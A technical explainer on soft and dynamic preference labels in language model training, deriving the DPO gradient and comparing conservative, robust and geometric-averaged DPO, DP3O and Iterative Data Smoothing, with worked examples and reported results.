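# Updating soft preference labels during language model preference optimisation

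## Preference labels and the preferences a policy implies

Preference optimisation is a stage of large language model training in which the model learns from comparisons. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes that response more probable relative to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) lists this stage between instruction fine-tuning, which gives a model the basic ability to answer questions, and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. Preference optimisation mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

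Each verdict enters training as a number, called the label. Usually the label is 1 for the response that won, and it never changes. Some methods instead allow labels between 0 and 1 and move them during training towards the preference that the model's probabilities imply. These methods rely on one subtraction inside the loss function of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

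### From a comparison to a loss

A preference pair is a prompt x with two responses, y₁ and y₂, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set, contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a human preferred. Models can also supply the labels. In some of the experiments in *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with a ranking model, and kept the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest as rejected. The resulting data left out the scores, so pairs with small and large score gaps were labelled the same way.

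The label q is the probability that y₁ is the better response. A hard label is either 0 or 1, while a soft label can be any value in between.

To turn labels into a training signal, DPO borrows the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

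P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 1/2, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, π_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to response y after prompt x. The RLHF objective also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the same model before preference training. The penalty is β times the KL divergence of π_θ from π_ref, a measure of how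 far one probability distribution is from another, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its reference.

Rafailov and colleagues removed the separate reward model with a piece of algebra. For any reward, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can afford to compute that sum for a language model. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

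r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

and Z(x) depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses nothing except the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the current policy in place of the optimal one leaves a quantity that two forward passes can supply, the margin:

h = β log [π_θ(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)]

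Each term is the implicit reward of one response, which is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The logistic function converts the margin h into the implied preference p = σ(h), the probability that the current policy assigns to y₁ being the better response. When y₁ is the chosen response, the DPO loss for the pair is −log σ(h), and the full loss is the average of these pair losses over the dataset.

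Treating p as an ordinary probability requires care. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model gives a very small probability, and undefined where that probability is zero.

### One subtraction

The formula −log σ(h) covers only a label of 1. It is a special case of binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no prediction, which accepts any label:

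ℓ(h, q) = −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h)

Setting q = 1 gives back the DPO loss, and setting q = 0 gives the same loss with the two responses exchanged. To see what the label does during training, differentiate with respect to h while holding q constant. The derivative of log σ(h) is 1 − p, and the derivative of log σ(−h) is −p, so

∂ℓ/∂h = −q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p − q

The two qp terms cancel and only the difference remains. The chain rule then carries it to the parameters:

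∇_θ ℓ = (p − q) · β · [∇_θ log π_θ(y₁ | x) − ∇_θ log π_θ(y₂ | x)]

The reference policy drops out of the bracket because it does not depend on θ, and the label does not appear there either. The bracket gives the direction in parameter space that favours y₁ over y₂, and the factor p − q sets the size and sign of the step along it. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a label above p widens the margin and a label below p narrows it. Any method that changes labels and keeps this loss therefore works only through p − q. It can strengthen, weaken, cancel or reverse the update from a pair.

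For a hard label of 1, the factor is p − 1 = −σ(−h). This is the weight that Rafailov and colleagues give in their main text, where they describe it as higher when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Their appendix swaps the chosen and rejected responses partway through the derivation, but Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* has the correct signs throughout. For comparison, Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model to raise the log-probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones without this weight, so the push did not weaken during training. When given Reddit posts to summarise, this model produced a few sensible words and then repeated the word "when".

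Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same subtraction at the level of a single response. They compared how often a response truly wins with how often the policy implies that it wins, averaging both rates over all the responses it is compared with in the data. After one small gradient step, the response becomes more probable if the true rate is higher than the implied rate, and less probable if it is lower. The change in its implicit reward is proportional to the gap between the two rates and to how often the response appears in the data, so a response that never appears gets no update.

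Some preference losses do not fit this scheme. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces the cross-entropy with a squared error, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives as (h − 1/2)² for a pair whose first response won. Its derivative, 2(h − 1/2), grows linearly with the distance between h and the fixed target of 1/2, whereas p − q never exceeds 1 in size.

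### Where the margin stops

The push on a pair vanishes when p = q. Solving σ(h) = q gives the stopping point:

h = log [q / (1 − q)]

For a label q, the loss is smallest at h = log(q/(1 − q)), which is about 2.2 when q is 0.9 and about 0.4 when q is 0.6. A hard label, q = 1, has no such point because q/(1 − q) has no finite value there. The derivative of its loss with respect to h is −1/(1 + e^h), whose magnitude shrinks quickly as h rises but never reaches zero.

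| Margin h | Implied preference p | p − q, label 1 | p − q, label 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | −0.500 | −0.400 |
| 1 | 0.731 | −0.269 | −0.169 |
| 2.2 | 0.900 | −0.100 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | +0.082 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 | +0.100 |

The sign changes in the last column because a label of 0.9 pulls the margin h back towards 2.2 once h has passed that value. Under a hard label, nothing pulls the margin back, so it keeps growing, though more and more slowly. If gradient descent could move h directly in very small steps, h would grow roughly as the logarithm of training time, so raising it by another 2.3 would take about ten times as much total training time.

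A margin of 2.2 can require a large change in the policy, because the margin is scaled by β. The policy has to multiply the odds between the two responses, relative to the reference, by 9 to the power 1/β. This factor is 81 at β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, and about 3.5 billion at their default of 0.1. Because responses are long, the change per token is much smaller. Even the larger factor, spread over 200 tokens, is a change of around 12 per cent per token.

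*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes how DPO can end up under-regularised and converge to a policy that always gives the same answer, whereas IPO's squared loss discourages the policy's log-ratios from straying far from the reference's. IPO stops at a finite point, h = 1/2 in the form above, as would cross-entropy with a label of about 0.62. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* mentions a synthetic bandit experiment, with only a handful of possible actions, in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. Such a small experiment gives little indication of how soon overfitting would appear in a language model, where training usually ends long before the margins get very large.

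Hard labels stop widening the margin in one situation, when annotators disagree about a pair and the dataset keeps every verdict. If nine of ten annotators prefer y₁ and each verdict is a separate row, the average push is 0.9(p − 1) + 0.1p = p − 0.9. This is exactly the push from a single soft label of 0.9, and it reaches zero at p = 0.9. So the margin's unlimited growth comes from having one verdict per pair and treating it as certain.

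Human judgements are often uncertain. When Rafailov and colleagues had several people judge the same summaries, the judges agreed with each other 65 per cent of the time on comparisons between DPO and the reinforcement-learning method PPO, and 87 per cent of the time on a more lopsided comparison. If every pair were equally hard and each judge independently picked the better summary with the same probability, 65 per cent agreement would correspond roughly to a label of 0.77 and a stopping margin of 1.2, and 87 per cent to a label of 0.93 and a margin of 2.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so no single label would suit them all. Label smoothing, which softens every label by the same amount, ignores that variation.

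The analysis so far treats each pair's margin as if it could be adjusted independently. In a real model the pairs share parameters, so a training step on one pair also changes the margins of others. When Kim and colleagues trained on a single pair for one step, the chosen response became more probable, the rejected one became less probable, and unrelated responses hardly changed, as the formula predicts. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable. When the batch contained many pairs, the probabilities of many chosen responses fell.

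That is possible because h measures only a difference. Lambert points out that DPO training tends to lower the probability of both responses, but lowers the rejected one more. A wide margin therefore does not prove that the policy has become more likely to write the chosen response.

### The implied preference before training

In standard DPO, the policy starts as an exact copy of its reference. Both log-ratios in h are then zero, so h = 0 and p = 1/2 for every pair. This is true however good the starting model is, because h measures how the policy has changed since the start of training. The initial gradient of the loss with respect to h is therefore −0.5 for every pair with a hard label of 1, and −0.4 for every pair with a label of 0.9.

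This is awkward for methods that move labels towards p. At the first step p carries no information about the pair, so moving a label towards it only moves the label towards 1/2. Any information p carries later comes from the labels used in training. Online versions of DPO face this problem repeatedly. In Kim and colleagues' algorithm, each round uses the latest policy as its new reference, so if training in that round also starts from the latest policy's weights, p is again 1/2 for every pair.

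Losses without a reference policy behave differently. SimPO, the best known of them here, scores a response by its average log-probability per token. For a pair in which y₁ is the chosen response, its margin is

h = (β/|y₁|) log π_θ(y₁ | x) − (β/|y₂|) log π_θ(y₂ | x) − m

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and m is a constant target margin by which the winner should lead. (Meng and colleagues write the target margin as γ, a letter that will stand for something else below.) They recommend a β between 2 and 2.5 and a target between 0.5 and 1.5.

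In SimPO, no terms cancel at the start of training, so the implied preference already reflects which response has the higher average log-probability per token under the starting model. Suppose this average is −0.8 for y₁ and −1.0 for y₂. With β = 2 and no target margin, h is 0.4 and p is about 0.60 before any preference training. A target margin of m = 1 changes h to −0.6 and p to about 0.35, even though y₁ still has the higher average. Anyone building labels from SimPO's p therefore has to decide whether to include the margin. With the margin included, swapping the two responses no longer just flips the sign of h, though the rule p − q still holds as long as m stays attached to the response the annotator chose.

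An informative starting value is not necessarily a correct one. Before preference training, the likelihoods show what the model tends to write, and a fluent wrong answer can easily score above a clumsy right one. DPO removes this starting bias. Meng and colleagues show it by rearranging the DPO loss so that the reference terms form a margin specific to each pair:

β log π_ref(y₁ | x) − β log π_ref(y₂ | x)

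Up to length normalisation, DPO subtracts from each pair the same starting gap in likelihood that SimPO leaves in.

The two implied preferences therefore measure different things even after training. In DPO, p above 1/2 means that the policy has moved towards y₁ relative to the reference, but y₂ may still be more probable under the policy. Meng and colleagues examined training pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, and found that almost half of the pairs on which a DPO model gave the chosen response the higher implicit reward still had a higher average log-likelihood on the rejected response. This conflict cannot arise in SimPO, because its reward is the average log-likelihood multiplied by a constant.

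### Labels that depend on the policy

The derivation of p − q held the label constant, which is automatic when the label comes from a file. When the label is computed from p, it changes with the parameters, and the software that calculates gradients will by default differentiate through it too, adding a term to the gradient. A stop-gradient prevents this by using the label's current value but treating it as a constant when taking derivatives. In the PyTorch library the command is `.detach()`, which Rafailov and colleagues' published DPO code applies to the implicit rewards it returns alongside the loss.

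*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) uses the term "dynamic labels" for labels that move during training. Methods that use them differ mainly in where the new label comes from, how fast the label moves, and whether they put a stop-gradient on the label or let gradients pass through it. The new label can come from a model's prediction for the pair, the value that would make the gradient vanish, an estimate of whether the annotator made a mistake, or, for pairs that nobody has judged, the policy's own preference. A method can recompute the label from scratch at every step, or store a label for each pair and move it a fraction γ (the label update rate) of the way towards its new value at each update. Speed matters because once the label has caught up with p, p − q is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

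## Soft labels that stay fixed during training

The simplest soft label is a constant chosen before training starts. Annotators sometimes record the wrong winner, and this is assumed to happen with the same probability ε for every pair, where ε is called the flip rate and is below one half. In a 2023 note, Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, proposed giving the recorded winner a label of 1 − ε instead of 1, and called the method conservative DPO. It applies label smoothing, a common technique for training classifiers, to preference pairs.

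### Choosing ε means choosing a margin

With y₁ as the recorded winner, the conservative loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h)

This is the cross-entropy loss with q = 1 − ε, so the margin stops at

h = log[(1 − ε)/ε]

This target margin is 4.6 when ε is 0.01, 2.2 when ε is 0.1 and 0.85 when ε is 0.3. PyTorch's published code computes the same loss, and a comment in it says the smoothing parameter encodes uncertainty about the labels. But someone who only wants the margin to stop at 2.2 can set ε to 0.1 without believing that a tenth of the labels are wrong. Used this way, conservative DPO resembles IPO but penalises overshooting less, because the gradient that pushes the margin back towards the target never exceeds ε.

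The stopping point comes from an upper bound, not from the assumption about flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the exact probability of recording y₁ as the winner, (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). The negative logarithm of this probability keeps falling as p rises towards 1, so it has no finite stopping margin for a single recorded verdict. They then use Jensen's inequality to bound it from above by the conservative loss, which does have a finite target.

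### Robust DPO corrects the average

Chowdhury and colleagues object that the conservative loss is biased because its average over random flips differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. For example, suppose y₁ is always the better response, annotators choose it nine times in ten, and the dataset has many rows for the pair, one per judgement. Plain DPO settles at p = 0.9. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 labels nine rows in ten 0.9 and the rest 0.1, for an average of 0.82 and a margin of 1.5. Annotation noise had already lowered the average label from 1 to 0.9, and smoothing lowers it further.

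Their alternative is robust DPO. Writing L(h) for the ordinary DPO loss −log σ(h), the robust loss is

[(1 − ε) L(h) − ε L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

The conservative loss adds the term for the reversed pair, whereas this loss subtracts it and rescales the result. The recorded winner's label becomes (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is above 1, and the loser's becomes −ε/(1 − 2ε), which is below 0. For ε = 0.1, these labels are 1.125 and −0.125. In the example above, they average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, which is the clean label.

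A label of 1.125 is no longer a probability, so p can never reach it. For one pair with one verdict and ε = 0.1, the two losses behave as follows.

| Margin h | Conservative push, p − 0.9 | Robust push, p − 1.125 | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.400 | −0.625 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.2 | 0.000 | −0.225 | 0.325 | −0.169 |
| 4 | +0.082 | −0.143 | 0.418 | −0.482 |
| 8 | +0.100 | −0.125 | 0.800 | −1.000 |

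The conservative loss has its minimum at a margin of h = 2.2. The robust loss has no minimum, because at large margins it keeps falling by about 0.125 per unit of h. If gradient descent could move h directly, the margin would grow in proportion to training time, rather than logarithmically as it does under a hard label. Robust DPO therefore doesn't prevent the margin on an individual pair from growing without limit.

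It also pushes harder in the wrong direction when the recorded label is wrong, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the errors cancel on average. This requires pairs to share parameters, because a model flexible enough to fit every pair separately would fit the wrong labels too. Their error guarantee assumes that the parameters are bounded, which rules out infinite margins, and that the responses cover the range of features well.

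The correction also requires more data. According to their bound, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many noisy pairs as DPO would need clean ones, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. More pairs are needed because random flips add variance to the robust loss. By their variance formula, the flips give the loss for a pair with margin h a standard deviation of about 0.4|h| at ε = 0.1 and 2.4|h| at ε = 0.4.

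In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues had a GPT-2 model continue film reviews and used a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They dropped pairs with nearly equal scores and reversed 40 per cent of the remaining preferences at random. After 1,000 training steps, robust DPO had a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on clean data. On the noisy data, plain DPO reached 0.88 and conservative DPO 0.83. The conservative result is expected, since an ε of 0.4 allows a margin of only 0.4. The set-up favoured the robust loss because the experimenters chose the flip rate themselves, and dropping the close pairs made a clean label of 1 nearly right.

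The flip rate in real annotations is unknown. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values of ε for robust DPO and got the best accuracy with 0.1, which they then also used for conservative DPO. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, robust DPO improved the starting model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses by 51.2 per cent, DPO by 45.8 per cent and conservative DPO by 39.2 per cent. Conservative DPO might have done better with an ε tuned for it.

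The two methods are easy to confuse in practice. In Hugging Face's widely used training library, TRL, the same `label_smoothing` argument sets ε for both, according to a version of the *TRL documentation*. Setting it to 0.1 gives a label of 0.9 or 1.125, depending on the loss type.

### Weakening the push instead of moving the target

Furuta, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use soft labels to decide how much each pair should count, rather than to set a stopping point. The labels differ from pair to pair. They could come from the share of annotators' votes, but in the experiments they came from the probabilities a larger language model gave to "(1)" and "(2)" when asked which response was better.

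Take q between 0.5 and 1, with y₁ as the favoured response. Geometric-averaged DPO replaces the winner's probability in the DPO loss with π(y₁ | x)^q · π(y₂ | x)^(1−q), a weighted geometric mean of the two responses' probabilities, and the loser's with the mirror image. It does this for the policy and the reference alike and ignores the normalising constants. On taking logarithms, most of this collapses and the loss becomes

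−log σ((2q − 1)h)

The derivative of this loss with respect to h is −(2q − 1)[1 − σ((2q − 1)h)]. At q = 1 this is ordinary DPO, and at q = 0.5 the pair has no effect. For any label in between, the gradient is smaller than DPO's at the start but never changes sign, so there is no finite margin at which the updates stop.

At h = 0, where standard DPO training begins, the derivatives of the geometric and conservative losses both equal 0.5 − q, so the two methods take the same first step and differ only afterwards. With q = 0.6 and h = 1, conservative DPO has a gradient of magnitude 0.13 that reduces the margin, while the geometric version has one of magnitude 0.09 that still widens it. The difference is clearest at q = 0.5, where conservative DPO pushes the implied preference back towards one half whenever the policy departs from it. Furuta and colleagues regard this update as unnecessary when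 both responses are equally good.

Their broader criticism of conservative DPO is an "objective mismatch". The conservative loss fits preference probabilities well, but when a model always picks its most probable output, that output depends on where the model's distribution peaks. They illustrate this with a toy problem of 100 actions whose rewards rise linearly. The training data cluster around two actions, one of which has a low reward. A conservative reward model fits the preferences accurately, but the policy derived from it still peaks in the low-reward cluster. DPO and the geometric version shift probability to better actions.

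The example is less damaging than it looks. The derived policy multiplies the data distribution by the exponential of the learned reward, which is the form of the RLHF optimum when β = 1. Even with an accurate reward, the optimal policy in this example peaks in the low-reward cluster because the objective pulls it so strongly towards the data. Lowering β would also move the policy towards better actions, without distorting the reward estimates.

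For the language model experiments, Furuta and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, and had the larger PaLM 2-L judge its responses against GPT-4's. Labels in the usual datasets cluster above 0.95, so the researchers built new pairs with more labels in the middle of the range, including three datasets of everyday plans based on Plasma Plan. Among these, "Skewed" leaves out labels of 0.8 and above, and "Stairs" has more low-confidence labels than high-confidence ones.

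| Dataset | DPO, wins (%) | Conservative DPO, wins (%) | Geometric-averaged DPO, wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 16.2 | 16.1 | 19.8 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 41.0 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Plasma Plan | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 67.6 | 44.6 | 72.4 |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 65.9 | 46.2 | 68.9 |

Geometric averaging performs best throughout, usually beating DPO by a few points. Conservative DPO falls much further behind on the planning data. A low target margin is a plausible cause, since a label of 0.75 sets the target at 1.1. When the most confident labels were removed, conservative DPO's win rate against PaLM 2-L fell from 76.0 to 68.6 per cent, as expected if this explanation is right, but its win rate against GPT-4 rose. The choice of β also matters, because a smaller β would have let conservative DPO change the policy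 more for the same margin. On Plasma Plan, the geometric version worked best at β = 0.3 and DPO at 0.1. PaLM 2-L also supplied the training labels, so these wins are by the standards of the model that produced the training preferences.

There is better evidence that a model can fit preferences well without writing good text. Furuta and colleagues used the trained policies to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. DPO's accuracy was 94.0 per cent on pairs like those in training, but fell to 61.6 per cent when one of the plans came from GPT-4. Conservative DPO had the best average accuracy, despite writing much worse plans.

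One experiment uses no fixed labels. The policy generates new pairs during training, and its own implied preference p becomes the label, with a stop-gradient. Geometric-averaged DPO improved markedly under this self-preference labelling, while plain DPO, which rounded the same preferences to hard labels, got worse. If the label is recomputed at every step, q = p in both derivatives. The conservative push p − q is then zero, while the geometric push strengthens the policy's existing preference, whichever response it favours, and does so more gently when p is close to one half.

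### Labels from a separate preference model

The labels can also come from a model trained for the purpose. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, call their version DP3O. They first train an explicit preference model, a copy of the starting language model with an extra layer that outputs a score, on the same pairs that will later train the policy. For each pair this teacher gives a probability t that the recorded winner is better. The label is then

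q = α + (1 − α)t

where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the original hard label. With α = 0.5, a teacher probability of 0.95 becomes a label of 0.975 and a target margin of 3.7. A teacher probability of 0.2, meaning that the teacher thinks the annotator was wrong, becomes 0.6 and a margin of 0.4. At that setting the teacher can nearly cancel a verdict but never reverse it, because q cannot fall below α. Zhang and colleagues describe this as dynamic label smoothing, but the labels vary only between pairs. Once the teacher has scored the data, they stay put.

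The teacher's labels help even though it is trained on the same data and adds no new information. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher being worse at memorising. Policies trained with DPO's implicit reward could fit randomly flipped labels perfectly, while the teacher, an explicit reward model, stayed at chance. A model that cannot memorise individual mistakes has to rely on what similar pairs have in common, so its probabilities smooth out some of the noise. They also prove that using true preference probabilities would give a training loss with no more variance than using hard labels. An imperfect teacher introduces bias, and they say that whether the reduction in variance outweighs this bias depends on the problem.

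They tested this on 4,700 single-turn prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia as the policy. A Mistral-7B reward model, used in place of human judgement, labelled the pairs and scored the results. One baseline, d-DPO, from *Robust Preference Optimization* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024), fits the policy's implicit reward differences to a reward model's by squared error. Another, iterative DPO, runs three rounds in which a preference model picks the best and worst of eight new responses for DPO to train on. The table gives average win rates against the base model and the dataset's chosen responses.

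| Method | Label for the recorded winner | No flips (%) | 30% flipped (%) | 45% flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 0.3 | 0.7 | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | 1.75 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 37.1 |
| d-DPO | none | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 |
| DP3O | varies by pair | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

Robust DPO beats plain DPO when its ε matches the flip rate but scores five points lower when no flips are added. Conservative DPO never beats plain DPO in these experiments. DP3O is the best of the methods that use only the original responses, at every noise level. Zhang and colleagues call it comparable to iterative DPO, but it scores nearly five points lower on clean data, though it took 1.55 hours to train against 2.67. With heavy noise, DP3O scores higher because iterative DPO turns a bad preference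 model's judgements into hard labels.

Every tested value of α below 1 beat plain DPO. Replacing the explicit teacher with an implicit one, which derives its probabilities from a policy as DPO does, lowered both win rate and reward. This suggests that the policy's own p, which some methods use for labels, may be a poorer source than a separate model trained on the same data.

The gains shrink on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses, DP3O's length-adjusted win rate with Mistral-7B was 17.6 per cent, against 16.6 for d-DPO and 15.1 for DPO. The 2.5-point lead that the paper claims over the strongest baseline is therefore its lead over DPO. With Llama-3-8B, DP3O scored 19.3 per cent, d-DPO 17.3 and DPO 18.2. DP3O tied with DPO on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, with both models. On grade-school mathematics, both DP3O models scored below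 the models they started from.

### One flip rate for every pair

A constant ε cannot distinguish reliable labels from mistaken ones. Suppose one annotator prefers a correct answer to gibberish, and another clicks the wrong button. With ε = 0.1, conservative DPO gives both preferences a label of 0.9 and trains both margins towards 2.2. A smaller ε would make both the good label and the mistake count for more. *RE-PO* makes this objection to preference optimisation in general, and instead estimates the probability that each label is correct. A constant ε also does not depend on how often the data compare a response, so a single lucky win gets the same label as a win that many other comparisons support.

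DP3O gives different pairs different labels, but it relies on the teacher equally for every pair, and the teacher's mistakes stay in the labels throughout training. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving each pair its own α, so that the hard label has more weight where the teacher is unreliable.

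## Moving labels towards the reward model's own predictions

A label can also change during training, as the model's predictions change. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) introduced this idea to reward learning for language models in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (IDS). IDS stores a soft label for each pair and, after every epoch (one pass through the data), moves it part of the way towards the current prediction of the separate reward model used in RLHF. Here p is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), the reward model's estimate of the probability that y₁ is better.

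IDS addresses two problems. The first is that reward models tend to overfit quickly, and their loss on held-out comparisons starts rising after about one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry reward models for a single epoch for this reason, and *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a commercial language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance in the second epoch. The second problem is overoptimisation, in which a policy's true quality first rises and then falls as it trains against the learned reward. Zhu and colleagues trace both problems to hard labels on comparisons that are rare in the data.

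### A thousand comparisons and one

Their example is a bandit, a problem in which the only decision is which of a few options, called arms, to pick. Arm 1 has a true reward of 1, and arms 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, arm 1 therefore beats either of the others with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons of arms 1 and 2, but only one of arms 1 and 3.

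The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the gap r₁ − r₂. Arm 1 wins about 731 of them, give or take 14, and the loss is smallest where the estimated gap equals log(731/269), which is 1.0. This estimate is typically off by about 0.07.

The single comparison has no such balance of wins and losses, so its hard label gives r₃ no finite stopping point. Because arm 3 appears nowhere else in the data, r₃ goes to minus infinity if arm 1 wins and to plus infinity if arm 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27.

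Either result makes the reward model's predictions badly wrong, because the true probability is 0.73 and the fitted one is 1 or 0. The expected loss on new comparisons of arms 1 and 3 therefore has no upper limit. Only the second result makes a policy that simply maximises the learned reward pick arm 3, whose true reward is 0.

Collecting more data helps if every pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons, because the estimates then converge to the true rewards. For their formal result, Zhu and colleagues instead set the rare pair's share to 1/n, where n is the total number of comparisons, so a dataset of any size contains one comparison of that pair on average. For large n, the chance of exactly one is about 0.37, and arm 3 wins it with probability 0.27, so the failure occurs about one time in ten.

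The gap would become infinite only if training ran forever. Early on, the frequently compared pair has the most influence. Zhu and colleagues show that one gradient step from equal rewards changes each arm's reward in proportion to its wins minus its losses. If arm 3 wins its only comparison, that difference is typically +461 for arm 1, −462 for arm 2 and +1 for arm 3, so arm 1 still comes out well ahead. They suggest this explains why stopping after an epoch or two works. But stopping early can leave the gaps supported by many comparisons smaller than they should be, and IDS is meant to let training continue without letting the rare comparison dominate the rewards.

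### Pessimism, the earlier remedy

Pessimism means lowering the estimated reward of options that the data cover poorly, so that one lucky win cannot make an option look like the best. The principle comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains on data collected in advance. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies it to preference data. The paper assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, fits it by minimising the cross-entropy, and derives a region around the fit that very probably contains the true reward function. Its algorithm scores each policy by its lowest value under any reward function in this region, then picks the policy with the highest score.

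In a four-action example from the 2023 paper, choosing the action with the highest fitted reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, however many comparisons there are. The loss from the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

For a bandit, the pessimistic estimate takes a simple form:

r_pess(a) = r(a) − λ_a/√n

The penalty λ_a is larger for arms with few comparisons. It is the length of arm a's column in the matrix (L + εI)^(−1/2), where ε is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Each diagonal entry of L is the fraction of comparisons that involve one arm, and each off-diagonal entry, which corresponds to a pair of arms, is minus the fraction that compare those two arms. In the thousand-to-one example, with a pseudo-inverse in place of ε, the formula subtracts about 0.67 from arm 3 and about 0.33 from each of the others.

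Pessimism does not help when a reward estimate has gone to infinity, so its guarantee assumes bounded rewards, as well as good coverage of the best option. A neural reward model may be unbounded, and calculating confidence intervals for one is difficult and computationally intensive. Zhu and colleagues designed IDS to produce a similar effect without requiring bounded rewards or confidence intervals.

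### The algorithm

Each pair's stored label q starts as the annotator's verdict, 1 or 0. The algorithm then repeats three steps until the reward model converges.

1. Train on the current labels. The parameters move by θ ← θ − η∇ℓ, where η is the learning rate and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss averaged over the pairs, with each q treated as a constant.
2. Predict every pair. The updated reward model gives p = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).
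3. Move every label. The new label is (1 − γ)q + γp.

Here γ is the label update rate, which Zhu and colleagues write as β. Their pseudocode updates the labels after each gradient step, but their description says this happens after each epoch. The first epoch uses only hard labels, as in ordinary training, so any benefit from IDS must come in later epochs.

Suppose the recorded winner starts with a label of 1 and the model's prediction for the pair stays constant. With γ = 0.7, the value used in the neural network experiments, the third step changes the label as follows.

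| Predicted probability that the recorded winner is better | Label after 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.930 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| 0.5 | 0.650 | 0.545 | 0.514 |
| 0.2 | 0.440 | 0.272 | 0.222 |

In the first row, the model has learned to predict the annotator's choice, and the label settles near 0.9, which gives a stopping margin of 2.2. In the second row, the model has learned nothing about the pair, so the label falls towards one half and the push p − q fades before the annotator's choice has had much effect. In the third row, the model's prediction overrides the annotator's choice. At this update rate, one update reverses the label whenever p is below about 0.29.

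The three-armed bandit shows how this resembles pessimism and where it differs. Suppose all rewards start at zero, the labels on the frequent pair barely move, and the label on the rare pair almost immediately matches the reward model's prediction. Each comparison raises one arm's reward by as much as it lowers the other's, so r₁ ends near 0.5 and r₂ near −0.5, while r₃ stays near 0. The best arm still ranks first, even if it lost its only comparison with arm 3.

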